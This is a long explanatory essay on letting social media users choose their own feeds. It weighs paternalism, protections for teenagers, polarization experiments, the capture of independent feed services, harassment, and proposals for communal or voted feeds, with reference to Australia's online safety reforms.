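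### Does choice make users responsible for their own safety?

Several academics in Scimex's collection worry that a choice of feed will become an excuse for unsafe products. Amelie Burgess of Adelaide University says that the people most vulnerable to harmful algorithms may be the least likely to notice what is happening or change their settings. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney thinks that without an opt-in default, the plan still shifts blame for systemic harms onto individuals. Daniel Angus of Queensland University of Technology compares online safety to workplace safety, where nobody expects workers to manage every risk alone.

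Jacqueline Boaks, a philosopher at Curtin University, argues from the principle that "ought implies can", which means that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. Users can't redesign a platform but the company can, so the duty falls on the company.

This is a weak reason to withhold choice, though it does show that choice alone isn't enough. A worker who chooses her own chair can still expect her employer to put a guard on the machine. In its *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026), Digital Rights Watch welcomed the duty of care in principle because it would move the burden from individuals to corporations. The choice of feed is only one part of that duty.

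But the September draft included no duty to protect adults from harmful design features, as Michael Davis pointed out in a 2026 analysis for the University of Technology Sydney. An adult who found her feed addictive would have had little recourse besides the opt-out, which Davis called cumbersome and inflexible. The final deal partly addressed this. The government agreed to fine platforms that fail to protect users from harm caused by addictive algorithms, and Information Age reports that companies must cover "addictive tools" in annual risk assessments.

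The objection rests partly on a factual claim, that vulnerable people use feed settings less than others do. This is plausible, but researchers should test it. Megan Lim of the Burnet Institute wants to know whether people understand the choice, whether they use it and whether it reduces their exposure to harm. The objection also rests on a value judgement, that companies should be responsible for protecting users even when those users could have protected themselves.

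Anyone who accepts that judgement has to accept some paternalism, because a platform that protects adults who haven't asked for protection is making decisions for them. This paternalism is easiest to defend when the change takes nothing away, such as ending autoplay for people who can still press "play", and harder to defend when the platform hides lawful posts that a user has asked to see.

### Is a simple switch too crude?

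A user who is tired of arguments may still like most of what strangers post, such as carpentry videos. If the only alternative is a following feed, she has to give up those videos to avoid the arguments. Agata Stepnik of the University of Sydney makes this objection in Scimex's collection, saying that people may want a limited number of recommendations alongside posts from accounts they follow. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Webinar Deck* (2025) uses the heading "The False Choice" for an Oklahoma bill with a chronological opt-out.

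A crude choice is also poor evidence of consent. If she keeps the ranked feed for the carpentry videos, the platform can say that she chose the ranking, including the quarrels it shows her. Switching it off doesn't stop the company from collecting data, and Kaafar says that people who opt out of the feed still can't opt out of being profiled.

Jean Burgess of Queensland University of Technology adds that a feed limited to followed accounts may show people fewer perspectives, and that most users are unlikely to stick with a feed that doesn't engage them. If so, people would have rejected only one rather dull alternative, even though the figures could be read as showing that they prefer ranking by engagement.

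Still, people can understand a switch in a few seconds, and a regulator can check whether it works. The studies of feed design found that even volunteers soon tired of elaborate controls. It would make sense to ask everyone one simple question and offer finer settings to those who want them. Stepnik thinks the draft left room for rules requiring more nuance. The survey of six countries, as Harrison describes it, doesn't show whether many people want a middle option. How much effort a company owes the minority who would use one is a question of fairness.

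### Children

Mill's principle applied only to adults, and few people object to paternalism towards a six-year-old. People disagree about who should decide for children, and at what age children should start deciding for themselves. Henderson, in *Coalition backs parents and transparency as Labor pushes sweeping new eSafety powers*, says parents should be in charge, "not Silicon Valley and not Canberra". New York and California largely let parents decide about feeds, while Australia bars under-16s from having accounts.

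A parent knows their child better than a minister does, but may know very little about the feed. Danielle Einstein, a psychologist quoted by Macquarie University, doubts that awareness of persuasive design is enough for young people, since they may recognise it and keep scrolling. That supports protecting them by default. The same argument applies to many adults, and Einstein is concerned that the protections stop at 18. McGrane also doubts that content promoting eating disorders or extreme misogyny stops affecting people when they turn 18.

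Two parts of Australia's plan are hard to reconcile for 16- and 17-year-olds. Albanese and Wells promised a choice of feed to everyone over 16, but also said that services must protect under-18s from addictive features. The September draft listed recommender systems among the features harmful to children. Davis therefore expected that platforms would find it easiest to comply by removing recommendations for 16- and 17-year-olds too, which would leave those users nothing to choose between.

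American teenagers can now opt out of Instagram's algorithm, but adults can't (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). Meta made the change as part of its settlement with the states' attorneys general. If the argument were only about autonomy, this would be backwards, because adults have the stronger claim to decide for themselves. Teenagers got the option because the states had accused Meta of harming children.

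Protecting teenagers by removing recommendations has drawbacks. Lim's research suggests that social media can help young LGBTQ people find support and explore their identities, but some of them may not know whom to follow without recommendations. A UTS newsletter (2026) warns that opting out could further reduce young people's contact with news. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults should protect the choices a child will be able to make later. A feed that encourages compulsive use could narrow those choices, and so could a ban that hides whole subjects.

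Showing 16- and 17-year-olds a feed of accounts they follow by default, but letting them change it themselves, perhaps after a day's delay, seems a reasonable compromise. It rests on the factual premise that they are more susceptible than adults to a compulsive feed, and the value judgement that their choices deserve considerable respect but not yet as much as an adult's. It also requires platforms to know who is under 18. As McGrane points out, they may have to collect a lot of personal data or rely on age checks whose accuracy is still uncertain. Adults would then give up some privacy for a rule that doesn't protect them.

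## Could letting people choose their feed harm others?

Stopping an adult from choosing a feed is paternalistic if the aim is to protect her, but not if the aim is to protect other people. Mill, who opposed paternalism towards adults, still thought society could restrain people to prevent harm to others. Someone who picks a feed that spreads hatred of immigrants may treat the immigrants she meets worse, and they had no say in her choice.

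This argument for limiting choice holds only if people choose feeds that are narrower or more hateful than the ones they would otherwise see, those feeds change what they believe or do, and the change hurts somebody. A few small experiments have tested whether people narrow their own reading. The larger experiments that changed people's feeds found little or no effect on political attitudes, and they didn't measure harm to third parties.

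### Do people choose to hear only their own side?

Hogg and colleagues see promise in middleware but give a strong account of its risks. People may pick feeds that match their beliefs, see those beliefs challenged less often and become surer of false ones. At the extreme, somebody could run a "QAnon feed" for believers in the conspiracy theory that a secret ring of child abusers controls American politics. A platform can show everyone a warning label on a false post, but an independent service's label reaches only the people who chose that service, and believers are unlikely to choose it.

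An early experiment, reported in University at Buffalo's *Study finds customized content on political websites hurts democracy* (2017), supports part of this worry. Researchers surveyed people's political attitudes and a month later randomly assigned them to one of four political websites. Users could tailor one site themselves, software tailored another to their survey answers, a third combined both methods and a fourth had no tailoring. Tailoring led people to read more that they agreed with and less that they didn't, whether they or the software did it. The result is as much a reason to worry about the feeds platforms already personalise as about letting people choose. In Dylko, Dolgov and colleagues' *Impact of Customizability Technology on Political Polarization* (2018), the same team reported that automatic tailoring was less strongly linked to one-sided reading when users could also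 make changes themselves.

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test. In late 2021, 102 American voters spent about an hour rating political news articles up or down, and the software learned from their ratings. Half could also see what the software had inferred about them and use sliders to change how much news they got on each of 11 topics and its political slant. The researchers scored each person's top 200 recommendations for extremeness, from 0 (all centrist) to 2 (all strongly liberal or conservative). The table shows how the average score changed during the session.

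| Recommendations at the start | Sliders and votes | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | about −0.12 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | about −0.01 |

(The last two figures in the right-hand column follow from the differences the researchers reported.)

People with sliders who started with a lot of extreme news moved away from it, while those who started with the most moderate news moved slightly toward extreme news. These differences between the groups are statistically significant by the usual test, but not after correcting for multiple comparisons.

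The result on variety is firmer. Overall, people narrowed their news about as much with sliders as without them. On a scale from 0 (every article has the same slant) to 1 (an even spread across five slants), variety fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. A feed can become more moderate and less varied at the same time. For example, a list split evenly between strongly liberal and strongly conservative articles scores 2 for extremeness and 0.43 for variety, while a list of only centrist articles scores 0 for both.

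The people who could only vote believed they had seen diverse views until the researchers showed them a chart of what they had read. A feed could show its readers a similar chart, which would help them notice the narrowing without taking the choice away.

People may also choose variety when they think about it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to build a news feed from 15 Facebook posts. Their feeds were about as politically mixed as a ranking of the same posts by engagement, and the top posts came from more trustworthy sources. But the researchers chose a politically mixed set of posts, and the participants were choosing for an imaginary person while explaining their decisions aloud. They may choose less variety and less trustworthy sources when alone with their own phones.

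In Milli and colleagues' study of people's own Twitter timelines, the tweets people rated highest did include fewer from political opponents. But many tweets had equal ratings, and when the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A platform can therefore rank posts by a user's preferences and consider the effect on other people when she has no preference.

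On this evidence, people who can choose their feeds narrow their political reading, but not clearly more than software narrows it for them. None of these studies spent months following people who chose their own feeds. An average from 102 volunteers also can't show what a small group of committed conspiracy theorists would do if they controlled their feeds.

### Would a shared conversation break up?

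A broader fear is that people will stop hearing one another. In *The Great Social Media Diaspora*, DiResta argues that retreating from large platforms into smaller, politically uniform communities may make each community more content but "does little to bridge ties" between them. She worries that this will erode the shared spaces a society needs for compromise, and that personal feeds and blocklists could have a similar effect within a single network.

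Her argument is strongest when people leave for different networks, as many left-leaning users did when they moved from X to Bluesky. But two people who choose different feeds on the same network can still follow, quote and answer each other. Some people may also have less reason to leave if they can change their feed.

Personalised ranking already gives two neighbours different front pages. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) argues that like-minded clusters can form even without filtering software or a preference for similar people. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes research in which recommendations often gave people more varied connections than their own choices would have. A feed showing only the accounts people follow could therefore be narrower than a ranked one. The most useful evidence would be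 a measurement of how much people's feeds overlap before and after they get a choice, but there seems to be no such measurement from a large platform.

Keeping everyone on engagement ranking can harm others too, because each person's clicks help decide what other people see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which readers' clicks and highlights affected the order in which later readers saw news items. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalisation, items read by people with more extreme views became more popular. Such people tend to engage more. If 10 of them click on five articles each and 40 moderates click on one each, the 10 supply 50 of the 90 clicks.

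A less obvious risk is that choice could make the default feed worse for everyone who stays on it. By the same arithmetic, if 20 of the moderates left for calmer feeds and their clicks stopped counting, the share of clicks from people with extreme views would rise from 56% to 71%. A platform could avoid this by counting what people do in other feeds or by giving engagement less weight. The experiments on changed feeds were too small to detect such an effect.

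Some third parties may benefit when people choose their feed. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) cites research in which letting users choose among rankings helped niche creators as well as the users.

### Who could take over an independent feed?

Spammers and political groups have reason to want control of a popular feed, and a political group could buy it or pressure its owner. DiResta warns that when many small operators, mostly volunteers, enforce the rules separately, they leave gaps that spammers and state-sponsored manipulators can exploit. Keyword feeds are easy targets because any post with the right words gets in. Zhou and colleagues found that some feed creators instead include only accounts they have chosen, which keeps out spam from other accounts but also excludes their good posts.

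Someone who wants to influence what people see could reach more of them by controlling a tool for building feeds than by controlling any one feed. Greenwood and Garg report that Graze hosts thousands of feeds, many with tens of thousands of users. When Flipboard acquired Graze in an ordinary business deal, it took over the software behind all of them. A government or a wealthy donor could try to buy another such tool.

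Supporters of choice reply that a single ranking is even easier to capture, because one company can change what people see across a whole platform. DiResta gives recent examples in *Who Decides What You See?*. After the 2024 US election, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking and promote political content again, which she regards as part of an effort to win favour with the new administration. Under Elon Musk, X began to favour posts by paying subscribers.

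Suppose instead that 50 independent services each ranked posts for 2% of users. Anyone who wanted to influence half the users would have to capture 25 services. But if 40 of the 50 ran on one company's software, anyone who captured that company could reach 80% of users. The protection therefore depends on having many separate owners and tools as well as many feeds. The argument is good in principle, but there seems to be no study of whether many rankers resist pressure better in practice. It is also unclear how often anyone has captured an independent feed.

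Some safeguards don't require a central ranking. Platforms could require feed operators to tell readers when a feed's owner or rules change. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, suggest looking for clusters of coordinated accounts and giving new or little-trusted accounts less influence. They acknowledge that this may penalise genuine newcomers.

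### Why a filter doesn't protect the target of abuse

A man can lose his job over a false accusation he never sees. Hogg and colleagues write that a tool that hides abuse from its target "does little to mitigate the harm if the content remains visible to others". This is clear without an experiment, and better filters can't fix it because they only change what the target sees.

A dispute on Bluesky in December 2024, which DiResta describes, shows why people with good filters still ask for common rules. A journalist whose writing on trans healthcare many trans users considered harmful became active there. Tens of thousands of people blocked him, and volunteers labelled his posts so that others could hide them. Even so, some users petitioned Bluesky to ban him. He complained to the moderators that people had threatened him and published his personal details.

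The filters also affected bystanders. Some people shared lists that blocked everyone who followed him, including journalists who follow people they disagree with. DiResta fears that people with nuanced views will keep quiet to stay off such lists.

People can choose their own feeds and still have to follow the same rules. On Bluesky, a custom feed lists posts but the company supplies them, so no feed in its app can display a threat or a leaked address that the company has removed.

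Common rules are harder to enforce when no single company controls the network. In 2019 Gab, a site popular with neo-Nazis, adopted the technology that Mastodon uses. Other servers blocked its posts from reaching their users, but Gab survived and grew. DiResta also reports that most volunteer-run servers are poorly equipped to deal with images of child abuse. These problems come mainly from splitting the hosting of posts among many servers, and a platform can offer a choice of ranking without doing that.

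Harassment is harder to address when each post is lawful. A thousand people mocking one woman may break no law, and a custom feed that collected her posts would make it easier for them to target her. A platform could ban feeds that target one person even if it allows each of the mocking posts, since the feed draws the crowd to her.

### Choosing a feed together

If one person's feed affects other people, perhaps groups should make some of the decisions about feeds. Cheng and colleagues propose several ways to do this but haven't tested them.

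The mildest is a communal feed, which a community designs around its shared values and publishes with a short statement of purpose. Its posts can come from people outside the community, unlike those in a Facebook group. Anyone may subscribe, so it adds to individual choice without restricting it. Cheng and colleagues think members would be less likely to drift unknowingly into an echo chamber if the community stated its values. But a community that states its values clearly can still exclude everyone who disagrees.

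A proposed "daily algorithm ballot" would change the feeds of people who hadn't taken part. Each morning, users in a region could vote on what they wanted more of, and the platform would adjust everyone's feed until the next day. In the proposal's example, the result is 30% more local news, 15% more views from across party lines and 20% fewer viral posts.

Such a vote might change very little. In the earlier example, the political quarrel scored 1.72 under X's 2023 weights, the holiday photos 0.48 and the road closure 0.19. If the vote raised the road closure's score by 30%, to 0.25, and cut the quarrel's by 20%, to 1.38, the order would stay the same. Giving the vote more weight would change more, but it would also let the majority impose more on everyone else. Cheng and colleagues list low turnout and vote manipulation as further risks, and suggest accepting votes only from verified accounts.

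They also propose "population-representative feeds", which would show political views in proportion to how many users hold them, so that the most active groups don't dominate. The platform could apply this to all feeds combined or to each feed separately, and the two versions conflict with individual choice in different ways.

Balancing the total number of posts from each party across all feeds leaves people free to choose, but it permits complete separation. If half the users support each party and everyone sees only their own side's posts, the total is still balanced. Other users' feeds could also have to make up for people's choices. Suppose 40% of users, all from one party, chose feeds with nothing from the other. To keep the total even, the remaining users' political posts would have to be 83% from the party those users excluded.

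Balancing each feed prevents this separation, but it overrides users who have asked for less politics or for posts only from their friends. Cheng and colleagues would let users decide how much to balance their own feeds, partly because seeing opposing views may polarise some people further. This protects users' choice, but people with the narrowest feeds could turn the balancing off. Both approaches require the platform to classify political views, which people who have turned off profiling may not want.

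Public-interest standards would make at least as much sense for a platform's default feed as for independent ranking services, since most people will probably keep using the default. Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring whether independent services promote posts that connect people across divides. Regulators or industry bodies could use the scores to set defaults, warn users, adjust a service's share of revenue or withdraw certification from the worst performers.

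The difficulty, as Hogg and colleagues admit, is deciding who defines a good score. China's government also presents its requirement that companies promote "mainstream values" as serving the public. A body that certified every ranking would be an obvious target for capture, and its capture would undo much of the benefit of having many rankers. Hogg and colleagues suggest that citizen panels might settle the most controversial questions.

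These methods work best together if they govern different things. Rules against threats and targeted harassment can apply to every feed, because choosing a feed gives no one the right to harm someone else. Votes or public standards can shape the default feed, and individuals can leave it for a communal feed or one of their own. People could still choose feeds that make them more hostile or misinformed without breaking any rule. To prevent that, someone would have to decide which lawful opinions adults may choose to read, and the current evidence of harm is too weak to justify giving a company or a government that power.
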